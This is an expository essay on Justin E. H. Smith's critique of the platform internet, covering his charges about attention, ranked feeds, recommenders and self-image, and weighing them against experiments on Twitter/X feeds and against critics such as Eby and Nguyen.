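# Justin E. H. Smith's critique of attention capture and the platform internet

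## Who Smith is and what he accuses the internet of

Justin Smith-Ruiu, who published as Justin E. H. Smith until 2023, is a philosopher and historian of science at Université Paris Cité. In two essays and a book published from 2019 to 2022, he argues that the commercial internet treats people's attention and personal data as raw material, makes people less free, and teaches them to regard themselves as data. His main target is social media platforms such as Facebook and Twitter (now X), which select what their users see and profit from their use.

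Smith earned his doctorate at Columbia University in 2000 with a dissertation on Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher who built a calculating machine in the 1670s and helped develop binary arithmetic. Much of his scholarly work since then concerns Leibniz and the life sciences of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Readers outside universities are more likely to know his magazine essays, his book *Irrationality* (2019), or The Hinternet, the online newsletter he has written since 2020.

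### From a rant to a book

Smith's critique began with "It's All Over", an essay he first posted on his blog and then published in the magazine The Point in January 2019. He asks whether a writer can still intervene usefully in public debate, and his answer is close to no. He compares writers to weavers after the industrial loom arrived, because a writer can spend days on a sentence and then find that the internet has already produced countless others like it. He attributes this to the power of metrics, the counts of likes, views, clicks and followers that platforms use to measure posts and people. Metrics, he writes, are turning selves into "financialized vectors of data".

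He explains that phrase through the history of transport. The first ships to cross oceans were just wood in water. By the age of colonial trade, insurers and investors had made each ship part of a system of contracts and risk calculations, which changed how captains sailed. Air travel changed in the same way, and a billionaire who wants to found an airline now finds it easier to lease planes than to get a route approved. Smith grants that this made flying safer, but he thinks that when the same thing happens to people, it destroys the subject, meaning a person considered from within, with their own thoughts, tastes and reasons. His closing example is a photojournalist who tracked down Pol Pot in Cambodia, and whose pictures got far fewer views than a selfie by the journalist's teenage niece. Smith retells the story from memory, and the essay relies mostly on anecdotes like this one. He also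 admits some doubt about his diagnosis, because at 46 he had trouble telling a real turn in history from the grumbling expected at that age.

The web page of the second essay, Smith's *You Are Not An Algorithm* (2021), is dated October 2021, but the text comes from volume 107, number 3 of the journal The Philosopher. The author note there presents *Irrationality*, published in April 2019, as his new book, so the essay dates from that year. In it Smith adds that people's new image of themselves as algorithms is false as well as degrading. He argues that it repeats the mistake of people in the seventeenth century who admired self-regulating stoves and took them as a model of the living body. He is also more hopeful than in "It's All Over", where he said that retreating from the metrics into handmade paper and fountain pens "changes nothing". He now holds that people can recover their subjectivity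 "at any time" by forming their tastes and opinions away from the machines.

Princeton University Press published Smith's book, *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, in March 2022. Two Spanish translations followed, *Internet no es lo que pensamos* (2023) and *Internet no es lo que crees que es* (2024). In the acknowledgments, Smith names his essay "It's All Over", an attack on metrics, as the seed of the book and the nearest thing to a viral hit he had ever produced. In an interview with Crockett (2022), also titled *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, he called the essay a "rant" and said that the book "tones down the polemics" because it has scholarly theses to defend. The book contains a formal list of charges, a philosophical account of attention and a history that starts well before the first computers.

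### What he means by "the internet"

In his introduction, Smith uses "the internet" to mean the sites that billions of people visit every day, above all social media. In technical usage, the internet is the whole network of networks that share a common set of protocols, and the World Wide Web is only one part of it. Smith calls his usage "reverse synecdoche", in which the name of a larger thing stands for a smaller thing inside it, and he defends it from ordinary speech. In a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Highlights from 'The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is'*, Twitter users who tell an opponent to "get off the internet" mean that the opponent should get off Twitter. Smith also points out that people who speak of "life on earth" usually have animals and humans in mind, even though the plants on earth outweigh the animals more than two hundred times over.

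He also speaks of the "phenomenological internet", the internet as people experience it. By that standard, he dates his own first use to a day in 1997 when he first saw a web page, though he had connected to a commercial computer network over his father's telephone line in 1980 and had already sent email for five years. He defined it more bluntly to Crockett as "the part that we are glued to" for most of our waking hours.

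This definition makes the book's most sweeping sentences narrower than they sound. Smith's condemnation of "the internet" does not extend to the French national library's digitised medieval manuscripts, which he enjoys consulting. The definition is loose, though. He gives Google as an example alongside Facebook, and one of his complaints covers paying bills and filing taxes by phone, neither of which is social media. Some of his accusations therefore fit the Twitter feed, while others fit the smartphone or the data business in general, and evidence about one of these does not automatically apply to the others.

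### When algorithms become a problem

Smith uses "algorithm" in two senses. In the strict sense, an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, and anyone can carry one out on paper. Smith notes that people understood the idea many centuries before it was named after the ninth-century Persian mathematician al-Khwarizmi. He told Crockett that algorithms in this sense are "neither good nor bad". In the loose sense, the word refers to the software that ranks posts or recommends songs, which social media users complain about as "the algo".

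Smith argues that the crisis starts when procedures once used for narrow questions come to structure social life as a whole, and that it worsens when people begin to think of themselves as algorithmic systems too. He dates the turn to the 2010s, though not always to the same year. Around 2011 he noticed that Facebook had stopped showing him his friends' posts in the order they made them. In the introduction he also says the hopeful era of computing, which he begins with Leibniz in the 1670s, lasted until about 2011, but in the interview he extends it to the middle of the decade. He had shared that hope, and when the Arab Spring revolts broke out, he was among those who hailed social media as a force for democracy. He bases his dating on memories like these and on political shocks such as the American election of 2016, not on a measured change in how people used the platforms.

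Smith thinks a neutral procedure becomes harmful mostly because of the interests of whoever runs it. He told Crockett that his explanation of what is wrong with social media was "just basic economics," since the companies earn more the longer people keep looking. He therefore objects to the purposes algorithms serve and to how much of life they now govern, and pointing out that long division is also an algorithm does not answer that objection.

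### The charges

Smith imagines the internet in the dock. He first dismisses the lesser offences, among which he counts the damage to journalism, music, film, publishing and higher education. Photography disrupted portrait painting and book illustration, he points out, without weakening anyone's capacity to depict the world, and he expects new practices to replace most of what the internet has swept away. The "principal charges" in the introduction all concern freedom, and the passage that Belshaw reproduces has four of them:

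- The internet is addictive. Smith understands freedom here as the power to act on long-term, higher-order desires, such as the wish to finish a book, and not on the short-term desire to look at the phone again.
- It shapes human lives by algorithms, and people who have to conform to them lose freedom to that extent.
- It escapes democratic control. Social media have become something like a public utility, closer to running water than to dry cleaning, but private companies run them without real responsibility to society. Smith borrows a maxim from the political theorist Michael Walzer: "what touches all should be decided by all."
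- It is a universal surveillance device, and so incompatible with political freedom.

Smith says the first charge interests him most, and that the four overlap. For example, a person may "like" a song only because software showed it to them. They have no say in how that software works, and the like may then help flag them to the police as a possible gang member or terrorist.

Smith's harshest conclusion from these charges concerns freedom, which he calls a difficult concept because it has many kinds. A Uyghur in a Chinese detention camp lacks freedom, and so does a hiker whose leg is caught under a fallen tree. A heroin addict, a wage labourer and an idler too absorbed in soap operas to notice what they might have become lack it in other senses. Smith claims that the internet helps to limit freedom in all these respects and is therefore "anti-human". If anyone could put it on trial, he writes,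 "its crime would be a crime against humanity", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *The internet's 'evil' designers made it as addictive as opioids*.

Smith's conclusion is stronger than his charges support. The first two, if true, show a loss of self-government, and the last two show a loss of political freedom. None of them concerns the hiker. If contributing to a limit on freedom were enough to make something a crime against humanity, wage labour would also qualify by Smith's own list. The verdict also conflicts with his promise, a few pages earlier, to offer calm analysis rather than apocalyptic hysteria. These objections don't apply to a more modest reading, that a service billions of people can hardly avoid makes it harder for them to direct their own lives and to govern themselves together. That is still a serious charge, and most of the book's argument requires nothing stronger.

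The first chapter contains a separate list of four things that Smith considers new in the present era. These explain how the internet does what he accuses it of.

He begins with a new form of exploitation. Employers have long exploited people's labour to extract natural resources; now, he writes, people's "lives are themselves the resource". A review of the book in Law & Liberty quotes his word for such people, "data-cows". Joshua Judd Porter, in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Internet Is Not What You Think It Is*, takes the comparison further, arguing that the oil industry damages human life as a side effect, while the attention business gets its value from the damage. That goes too far as a general rule, since a company can earn money from an hour of someone's attention whether or not the hour harmed them.

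The second novelty, in Smith's view, is the threat this economy poses to people's ability to use their attention in a way that lets them thrive. The third is the concentration of most of life in one device. People now conduct their friendships and quarrels, work, run errands, pay bills and file tax returns through the same screen. This useful device has become compulsory. Smith calls this concentration "affective condensation", a phrase he takes from the theorist Yves Citton, and he thinks it worsens both the exploitation and the loss of attention.

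Smith's last accusation is that the internet changes how people see themselves. Companies that depend on extracting information see human beings as sets of data points, and Smith thinks people will inevitably come to adopt the same view. Those who do best, or think they do, will then be the ones who can convincingly pass for "attention-grabbing sets of data points" and hide that they are subjects. In a passage copied out by the blogger marco in *The Internet is not what you think it is*, Smith illustrates this with Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pnin*. Pnin, a Russian émigré teaching at an American college, will not share the Sunday newspaper with his landlady because he cannot tell what is advertisement and what is not. Smith says that an author who has to promote books online can no longer make this distinction even about himself.

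The two lists match only in part. Among the charges, addiction corresponds to the novelty concerning attention, surveillance to extraction, and rule by algorithms to the reduction of people to data. The single device has no counterpart among the charges, and the lack of democratic control has none among the novelties, although Smith returns to it at the end of the chapter. Porter thinks that a reader can reject the case only by denying that focused attention matters or that human potential is worth developing. But someone could accept both and still doubt the factual claims that social media impair attention or that people come to see themselves as data.

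### How the book divides

Nearly all the polemic in Smith's book is in the first chapter, which takes up 43 of the 174 pages, going by the table of contents, and follows a 13-page introduction. The remaining 118 pages, about two thirds of the text, cover a long history: signalling among animals and plants, Leibniz and the idea of a thinking machine, the loom as an ancestor of the computer, and finally Wikipedia and the dream of a book that contains the world. Smith says this method is deliberate. Like Michel Foucault, the French historian of ideas, he thinks we understand some things best by tracing how they came about, but unlike Foucault he expects to find that they have stayed much the same through the ages. He leaves technology monopolies, disinformation and racial bias in software largely to others.

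Smith opens the second chapter with a retraction, writing that the internet is "not nearly as newfangled as the previous chapter made it appear". Readers have drawn different theses from the book. Kemp (2022), in *The Dream of Electric Sheep*, presents it as an argument that the internet is anti-human, while Belshaw takes its main point to be that the internet is no revolutionary break with the past. Both can be right, because "the internet" first means a new business that extracts attention and data from people while they communicate, and then means communication at a distance, which is old and which whales also practise. This distinction removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why the older history matters to a critique of the new business. Porter admits to having wondered what a seventeenth-century report of South Sea islanders who sent messages by talking sponge had to do with social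 media. In the interview with Crockett, Smith says that people who know how freely thinking minds first conceived these devices are better able to refuse to be dominated by them, though he does not know whether this will convince everyone.

The history can at most help with that refusal. The accusation itself depends on the first chapter. The longest part of that chapter, by a clear margin, is about paying attention and takes up 17 of the 43 pages.

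## Scrolling Twitter: how ranked feeds capture attention

Smith uses himself as his main example of captured attention. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quoted in its 2022 review of his book, he calls his hours of scrolling through Twitter a "moral failure on my part". He also blames the designers who "contrived to reduce me to this condition for profit".

Smith is easier on the user in the interview with Crockett, where he called it a "cop out" to blame the problem on weak character, since nobody will solve a global problem by working on individual behaviour. The two remarks are compatible if users are responsible for losing the hour and companies are responsible for making it so easy to lose. Smith also said that the people who designed scrolling and the like button were able to understand the powers they were unleashing, whereas he let these things into his life "like a Trojan horse"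 because they seemed "kind of neat".

### How a ranked feed works

Facebook's early feed, which Smith calls by its old nickname, the "fire hose", showed everyone's posts in chronological order. He recalls that after it disappeared, he saw "a lot more stupid stuff" and posts that seemed to nudge him one way or another. He argues that the company uses everything it knows about its users to keep them on the site longer, because longer visits bring in more money. In his view, this amounts to making the service as addictive as it can.

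Twitter, the site in Smith's confession, made the change later, introducing its ranking software in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). People who lost evenings to Twitter before then were reading a chronological feed, so ranking can be only part of what holds people there.

In a ranked feed, software orders the posts by how it expects each user to respond. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter's software was predicting ten kinds of response to each tweet, including a retweet, a reply and a pause of at least two minutes. A simplified example, which is not Smith's, shows what follows from such predictions. Suppose a company scores each post like this:

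score = 10 × chance of a reply + chance of a like

A friend posts an essay. The software estimates a 0.01 chance of a reply and a 0.10 chance of a like, so the essay scores 0.20. It gives a stranger's insult a 0.08 chance of a reply and a 0.05 chance of a like, so the insult scores 0.85 and appears first, even if it is a day old and the friend posted a minute ago.

The user in this example is twice as likely to like the essay as the insult, but the insult ranks higher because the company counts a reply as ten likes. If a reply counted as half a like, the essay would score 0.105 and the insult 0.09, so the essay would rank higher. The insult can rank first without anyone at the company preferring insults, as long as replies keep people on the site and the formula has no term for whether users will be glad the next day that they saw the post.

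### From attention to freedom

Smith gets from this business to a loss of freedom by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Sustained attention is a moral state as well as a mental faculty, and a thriving life depends on it.
2. Freedom, as the power to act on long-term wishes, takes sustained attention.
3. Platforms profit by exploiting attention and do nothing to cultivate it. They keep people moving from one thing to the next, which weakens sustained attention or leaves no time for it.
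4. Platforms therefore limit the freedom of the people who use them.

The claims about thriving and freedom are philosophical, and no experiment could refute them. The claim about what platforms do to attention is empirical.

Smith calls attention "irreducibly, a moral state", a phrase quoted by the bookseller Porchlight Books. He leads up to this claim with a long survey of earlier thinkers, including the Buddhist commentator Buddhaghosa, Descartes, Leibniz and William James. In *The Sophist Network*, a hostile review in The Nation, Eby (2022) calls the result "extraordinarily banal" and no better than a self-help book. A banal premise can still be true, though, and Smith's has more content than Eby allows. Smith told the interviewer Richard Marshall that philosophers do their job whenever they really pay attention, whatever the object, and pictured Aristotle in a tide pool holding up a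 sea cucumber. On that view, the problem with scrolling is how people look at the posts, whatever the posts are about. But a person could presumably study a single tweet as closely as Aristotle studied the sea cucumber, so Smith has to show that the feed discourages this.

Like Smith, Williams, a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, links attention to freedom. In *Stand Out of Our Light*, he argues that technologies compete for people's attention instead of supporting "the true goals we have for our lives". Some people may count an evening of jokes and quarrels among their goals. Smith can grant this, because his complaint is about the person who meant to finish a book and looked at the phone instead.

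In the interview with Crockett, Smith used cinema to show that a medium can cultivate attention. In 1895 the longest films ran for less than a minute. Within seventy years Andy Warhol had made *Empire*, which lasts more than eight hours and which Smith calls an incitement to "a marathon exercise of attention". He sees nothing like it coming from the internet so far. The comparison puts the internet at a disadvantage, because cinema had almost seventy years to develop, whereas the ranked feed, on Smith's own dating, was about eleven years old when he spoke. Warhol also worked outside the commercial film industry, so a fair counterpart would be a demanding work that an artist made online without a platform's business in mind. The example shows what Smith would like from a medium, but it is not evidence that anyone's attention has declined.

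Smith's criticism of the single device explains why people find it hard to stay away from Twitter. Someone who disliked films could avoid the cinema, but someone who picks up a phone to pay a bill also has Twitter in hand. Smith compares seeing "no service" on a phone in a state park to the suspension of gravity. Researchers could test whether the device itself makes matters worse by giving people the same feed on a phone and on a desktop computer, but the experiments on ranking vary only the feed.

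### What experiments on feeds have found

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about each tweet in random order. They report the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually considered small and 0.5 moderate. Anger was 0.47 SD higher in the ranked tweets, and hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 SD higher. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD.

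The participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. This question comes closest to testing Smith's distinction between impulses and considered wishes, and the results were mixed. People rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological one, although Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking increases the time people spend on the site. For political tweets, then, what keeps users on the site differs from what they say they want. For tweets of all kinds, people slightly preferred the ranked selection, by 0.06 SD, which does not fit the view that ranking in general works against users' better judgement.

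Smith could answer that people are often too distracted to notice that they are distracted, as the South China Morning Post summarizes his view. If so, their own ratings would miss part of the harm, but he would need another way to measure it. The method is also limited because judging twenty tweets one by one in a survey is quite unlike scrolling, and wanting to see a tweet is different from wanting to spend the evening on Twitter. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

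Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets each person said they wanted. It was less angry and partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, a feed that follows people's considered wishes could be both calmer and more one-sided.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of ranking over a longer period. In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching from ranked to chronological lowered it by 0.06 SD, too little to rule out chance. Of the people who had to give up the ranked feed, 79 percent said they used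 X at least as much as before, compared with 81 percent of those who kept it. About 15 percent of all participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, so these figures somewhat understate the differences. Ranking does hold people longer, as Smith says, but most of X's appeal to these users did not depend on it.

The experiment gives more support to his complaint about being nudged. Users who switched to the ranked feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. Of these users, 11.7 percent followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who gave up the ranked feed did not move back, partly because they kept following the accounts they had found through it. Neither switch measurably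 changed party loyalty, hostility between the parties or wellbeing. The experiment covered only one platform under one owner, and the direction of the nudge could well differ elsewhere.

These results also help explain an older one. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Engagement fell and the political content changed a great deal, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes. If ranking has lasting effects on what people think and whom they follow, switching it off for a few months will not undo them. Milli and colleagues add that such a study cannot detect how ranking changes what people write. If ranking favors angry posts, users may learn to write them, and those posts will then appear in chronological feeds too.

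Other work suggests that what a feed is ranked for matters more than whether it is ranked. Gauthier and colleagues describe an independent experiment on X in which researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing contempt for democracy or for the other party up or down the feed, and this affected users' feelings towards that party. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes software that lets people reorder their own feeds by any of 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025) reports interviews with users of Mastodon, a network with chronological feeds. They mostly liked chronological order, but some missed having software to put relevant posts on top, even though they had chosen a network without it. Smith can accept all of this because he objects to the purposes of algorithms and not to algorithms as such, but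 it does count against nostalgia for unranked feeds.

None of these studies measured the capacity to think. Researchers who study feeds usually use "attention" to mean something they can count. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), for example, uses it to mean engagement with posts. The paper models a chronological feed and finds that this engagement spreads more evenly over the accounts people already follow. A user could retweet more or fewer accounts without any change in their ability to read a difficult chapter.

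The evidence that ranked feeds damage people's ability to pay attention is indirect. Burnett, Loh and Schmidt (2026), in *The 'Attention Economy' Is a Lie*, cite the psychologist Gloria Mark, who has documented a steep decline over two decades in how well people stay on task at their screens. They also cite a survey in which 75 percent of respondents reported some kind of attention problem. Both findings fit Smith's account. But email, chat windows and colleagues' messages also interrupt work at a screen, and the two-decade decline began before the ranked feeds he complains of. The survey answers may partly reflect how worried people have become. Porter wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the damage to our ability to attend was "beyond doubt", but the evidence does not justify that certainty. A direct test would randomly assign people ranked or chronological feeds and then measure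 how long they could concentrate on a demanding text.

### Lives as a resource, without the word "capitalism"

Smith also concludes from the feed that the economy now uses people's lives as its raw material. Users look at the posts and also write them without pay, as what he called "unremunerated creators" in the interview with Crockett. In the book he describes "the extraction of attention from human subjects as a sort of natural resource", and claims that data has replaced labour as the driver of the main economy. Others have since taken up the comparison with mining. The Guardian's *How can we defend ourselves* (2026) calls the business "human fracking" and argues that to commodify attention is "to commodify our very beings". Smith mostly blames social media, but the Guardian piece argues that neither phones nor social media are the real problem.

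Eby thinks Smith describes an economic change without the concept he needs to explain it, since the word "capitalism" never appears in the book. Porter, however, reads the book as blaming capitalism and agrees with that view. The profit motive does appear in the book, though Smith was unsure whether his "basic economics" of social media counted as philosophy.

Eby's more specific complaint is about data and labour. He cites critics such as Evgeny Morozov and Rob Lucas, who dispute the idea that data has become the central commodity, and notes that technology firms still employ workers, make products and sell services. Other companies pay for advertising, so Facebook depends on the rest of the economy to fund it. Looking at an advertisement doesn't guarantee a purchase, and since users have only so much money to spend, showing them more advertisements eventually stops being profitable.

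These points refute the claim that data has displaced labour in the economy as a whole. They weaken the explanation of the feed much less, because it requires only that a platform usually earns more from a longer visit. Eby accepts that these companies get nearly all their revenue from advertising. He goes too far when he denies that advertising in general depends on attention, because nobody pays for a billboard on a road without traffic.

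He also asks how Smith would object to a Facebook that charged a subscription instead of running ads. By Smith's reasoning, such a service should be less gripping, because the company would want people to renew but would earn nothing from an extra hour of use. It could still be addictive if heavy users were the most likely to renew. Ending advertising might also leave Smith's complaints about surveillance and democratic control unanswered.

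Eby's best point is about the conditions that make people want these services, including shrinking leisure, unsatisfying work, and the decline of libraries, trade unions and neighbourhoods. Showing people fewer insults would not change those conditions. Smith's economic argument explains why companies want people's time, but not why people have so little else they would rather do with it. The X experiment gives some reason to take Eby's point seriously, since most people used the site as much as before when they didn't have the ranked feed.

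### An old complaint?

People have long complained that new media ruin minds. In a passage that the blogger ayjay (2026) quotes, Carol Iacono lists earlier alarms about comic books, novels and radio, and argues that the predicted disasters never arrived. She points out that cheap thrillers did not stop Dickens, Mill or Darwin from flourishing. This pattern is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of ruin, including Smith's talk of a crime against humanity, but it doesn't settle whether feeds do harm. We can learn little about the average reader from the careers of three exceptional Victorians. Ranked feeds, unlike comic books, also choose what to show each person based on what held their attention before.

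Smith worried in *The Point* that he might be guilty of "perennial fogeyism", and some of his evidence does sound like it. He was appalled that people in their thirties with doctorates discussed superhero films, and compared *Spider-Man: Into the Spider-Verse* to the automated nursery-rhyme videos that YouTube shows to infants. He also wondered whether he was just a bad loser who had failed to win a following online. Admitting this is to his credit, but it doesn't remove the bias. His memories of how the feed felt around 2011 need support from people who did not share his disappointment, and the experiments on ranking provide some.

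Weinberg (2026), in *Mini-Heap*, introduced the philosopher Lorna Finlayson's 2026 Boston Review essay "Is It the Phones?" as an inquiry into whether the worry over children and smartphones is a moral panic. In the paragraph that Heer (2026) reproduces in *Is It the Phones?*, Finlayson writes that research has so far found little correlation between digital technology and the ills people attribute to it. One explanation she offers is that the technology does both good, such as keeping friends in touch, and harm, and that the two roughly cancel out in the averages. She adds that this does not make the technology neutral. Heer is more sceptical of the panic and reports that some of the worrying trends have begun to reverse.

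Finlayson's point helps Smith answer readers who treat a weak correlation as proof of no harm. It also makes his task harder, because he can't assume that the harm outweighs the good for most users. Some of the good may even be of the kind he values, as when a feed leads someone to a long essay they would not otherwise have found and they read it to the end.

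## Spotify, online debate and Uber: people who see themselves as algorithms

Smith also objects to what people learn about themselves from using a feed, so even one that led them only to good essays would not satisfy him. He makes the psychological claim that people come to see themselves as algorithms, and the philosophical claim that they are mistaken. He presses this charge harder than any other, and most of his examples come from music, argument and work.

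### How a song suggestion becomes a self-image

Smith's usual example is Spotify's recommender, which uses a person's past listening to suggest songs with similar properties. Suppose someone plays Jimi Hendrix. The software queues Coldplay next because it classes both artists as "rock", a pairing that Smith complains about in *You Are Not An Algorithm*. The listener is tired and lets the song play. Spotify records this as well as the Hendrix song, so its data about the listener's taste now include a song that the software chose. After months of this, the listener starts to see the queue as a picture of their own taste. Once they believe a program can work out what they like from past behaviour, there seems little point in searching for music themselves, and the next suggestion is easier to accept.

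Smith compares this arrangement to a pact signed in blood, except that people now sign by clicking to accept terms and conditions they haven't read. He says they put their "subjectivity in pawn", which is not quite selling their souls. They start to see themselves from the outside, where nobody can tell what it is like to be them.

In The Point, Smith gives an example of the last step. Part of him doesn't want Spotify to suggest the band Smash Mouth, because a bad suggestion would mean that the songs he had played before it were bad too. He calls this the weak and immature part of himself. That part treats the suggestion as a judgment of the listener, but the suggestion is only a prediction of what the listener will play.

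Nobody disputes that Spotify records what people play and bases suggestions on it, but the claim about self-image depends on this kind of introspection. Smith gives two explanations of why people accept the suggestions. He told Crockett that they no longer recognise their own non-algorithmic nature. In the earlier essay he says that they are overworked and short of leisure. That explanation doesn't require them to believe anything false. People who leave the radio on all evening also let someone else choose the music, without drawing conclusions about human nature. Smith also writes that even at our laziest we know that recommenders are "dumb". If so, it is hard to see why we would take them as a guide to who we are.

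Smith's picture of the software is also incomplete. In Clearer Thinking's *Do technological innovations yield net gains in the long run?* (2023), a podcast interview, he compared Spotify unfavourably with the bargain bin of a used record shop, where the records have nothing in common. The host, Spencer Greenberg, replied that only some recommenders match songs by their properties. Others use collaborative filtering, which finds people who like the same things as you and suggests what else they like. If many Hendrix listeners also play Bach, such software can suggest Bach to a Hendrix fan, though the two share neither genre nor beat. Smith agreed that this was "very different" and closer to helping people communicate, but said he feared that soon nobody would be left who shared his tastes. That worry may be reasonable, but in raising it he blames other listeners rather than the software.

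### Opinions on a bingo card

In "It's All Over", Smith describes the same loop in people's opinions. Internet users circulate "bingo cards", grids in which each square holds a statement typical of a group, such as men's rights activists. When a member of the group offers a considered view, an opponent points to the matching square. The view then looks like the predictable output of a program, and the person who holds it may begin to doubt that they have views at all.

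Smith says this happens to him more or less every time he opens his newsfeed. He admires Adolph Reed Jr., a political scientist who criticises the way American institutions pursue "diversity", and he believed reading Reed had persuaded him. Then an academic he knew online wrote that Reed was a "very convenient ally" for a certain kind of white male leftist. Smith could have stopped agreeing with Reed, but nobody had given him an argument for doing so, and he would only have been exchanging his algorithm for one his peers preferred. He also read that users of the dating app Tinder advise one another to reject anyone who says they like William S. Burroughs, a novelist who shaped how Smith sees the world. Smith thinks he has good reasons for valuing Burroughs and would gladly explain them.

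These examples show a real mistake, which is to dismiss an opinion because it is predictable. Anyone can predict that an accountant will add seven and five and get twelve, but the accountant still has a good reason for the answer. The remark about Reed could be true of Smith without weakening Reed's arguments. The examples are much weaker evidence about software. People make bingo cards themselves, and they were dismissing opinions as products of class or upbringing long before Twitter. Platforms probably make this kind of dismissal more frequent, since a user can now meet it every day.

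Metrics are more closely connected to the software. Comparing the photojournalist's pictures of Pol Pot with the niece's selfie, Smith says that "the one reveals a subject and the other reveals an algorithm", though he doesn't mean to rank the pictures above the selfie. But view counts show only which picture more people looked at. The niece presumably had her own reasons for taking hers, and by treating it as the output of a program, Smith does to her what was done to him with the bingo card.

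Smith has a better example in his own behaviour. While preparing to publish *Irrationality*, he left talks with his publicists feeling vaguely guilty that he had too few Twitter followers to count as an "influencer", which he thought required at least five thousand. He played along with the promotion until he felt ashamed. His follower count did affect how he judged himself, although it didn't persuade him that he was an algorithm.

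### Likes as points

Smith accepts that people can do real things online. He told Crockett that someone who reads a scanned manuscript on a library's website is really doing archival research, and that a NASA employee who opens the observatory's screens at home is really observing the universe. He treats social media as an exception, and says that people on Twitter are almost never debating. In his view, they are playing a "debate-themed video game" in which likes are the points, much as players of Grand Theft Auto play a game about stealing cars. This is gamification, the addition of points, scores and rewards to an activity that is not a game.

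He thinks the game does political damage. Citizens who want to govern themselves by discussion need a neutral public space, and he believes the only possible one is now online. Someone can still print pamphlets in a basement, but their movement won't get far. Since the platforms exist to make money from people's use of them, he concludes that this public space is spurious. This is too sweeping, because parliaments, newspapers and union meetings still exist, and "online" includes newsletters like his own. But a person who wants to reach millions of strangers quickly has few options without a scoring system.

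*How Twitter Gamifies Communication*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, gives a more exact account of the harm. People talk for many purposes, including to inform, persuade, make friends and understand something together, but Twitter scores all of this talk by likes, retweets and followers. Points make an activity more enjoyable by making its goal simpler and clearer, so users get the pleasure only if they adopt the simpler goal. In Nguyen's sense, an activity is therefore gamified only when users start pursuing the points they are shown.

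Nguyen argues that likes are not a fair summary of what people value, even though each user can like a tweet for their own reasons. People usually press the button at once, so the count leaves out appreciation that comes weeks later. The total also reflects how many people were pleased, but not how much the tweet meant to them. The film site Rotten Tomatoes has the same defect. A film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100 percent, while one that half of them find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50. A teacher may be content with a remark that reaches only two students in a class, but on Twitter it would count as a failure. If everyone pursues likes, members of a community who had different reasons for speaking end up with the same one.

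A defender could say that likes are just a rule of thumb, like weekly mileage for a runner who wants to be healthy. Nguyen answers that a sensible runner stops counting miles when their knees begin to hurt, whereas Twitter's users can't change what Twitter counts. Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where a simplified measure replaces the richer value it stood for, as when someone takes up exercise for their health, buys a Fitbit and ends up caring only about their daily step count.

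Nguyen's account improves on Smith's comparison with Grand Theft Auto. All the players of that game know that the thefts are pretend, and nobody loses a real car. Part of the trouble with Twitter is that it isn't enough of a game. Most people take posts as sincere, so a user who will say anything for points misleads everyone who isn't playing. Nguyen also insists that the scores are an invitation that users can decline.

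People can undergo value capture without believing that they are algorithms. Someone can become obsessed with likes and still think of themselves as a free spirit. The evidence for value capture also consists mostly of recognisable examples, but it is a weaker claim and needs less support. Value capture may even help explain why most people in the X experiment used the site as much as before after losing the ranked feed. They saw posts in a different order, but they could still collect likes.

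### Uber drivers and step counts

Smith makes the same charge about work. He told Crockett that companies like Uber use points, as video games do, to keep people working, and that this "fundamentally changes what we think work is". He offers no evidence about how drivers see it. Nguyen describes a case that points the other way, in which Disney ranked its hospitality workers by speed on leaderboards. Productivity and injuries both rose. The workers hated the system, which they called the "electronic whip", but said they couldn't help being motivated by it. They changed how they worked without accepting the company's picture of them. Uber drivers may likewise collect points for the rewards and think no more about it.

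Self-tracking fits the charge better, because people often do it to learn about themselves. Smith mentions blood sugar, heart rate and the minutes a person spends sitting or standing. He worries that people will think such readings are all they need to follow the ancient Greek command to "know thyself". But a diabetic who checks their blood sugar learns something useful and can still ask whether they are a coward or a good friend. Smith claims only that there is a danger here, and his examples don't support a stronger claim.

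### Why Smith thinks the self-image is false

Smith argues that people who see themselves as algorithms have the comparison backwards. Engineers built machines to do some of what thinking people do, so any likeness is evidence of the engineers' intelligence, not a reason to conclude that people are like the machines. He says the seventeenth-century admirers of stoves made the same mistake, as did philosophers who began to picture the mind as a mirror when craftsmen learned to polish better mirrors. Later the computer became a model of the mind, and the video game a model of the whole universe. Smith observes that the earlier comparisons excited people, who thought they had discovered how nature worked, while those who now call themselves algorithms often just sound exhausted.

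This history is a good reason to be suspicious of any theory that likens people to the latest device, but it can't show that such a theory is false. Physiologists compared the heart to a pump, which people had already built, and they were right. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of computation, and its defenders don't rely on a loose resemblance to laptops. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", partly because we can learn about another being's inner life only by interacting with it. Smith needs a separate answer to such arguments. He evidently takes them seriously, since Agüera y Arcas is a contributing editor of The Hinternet.

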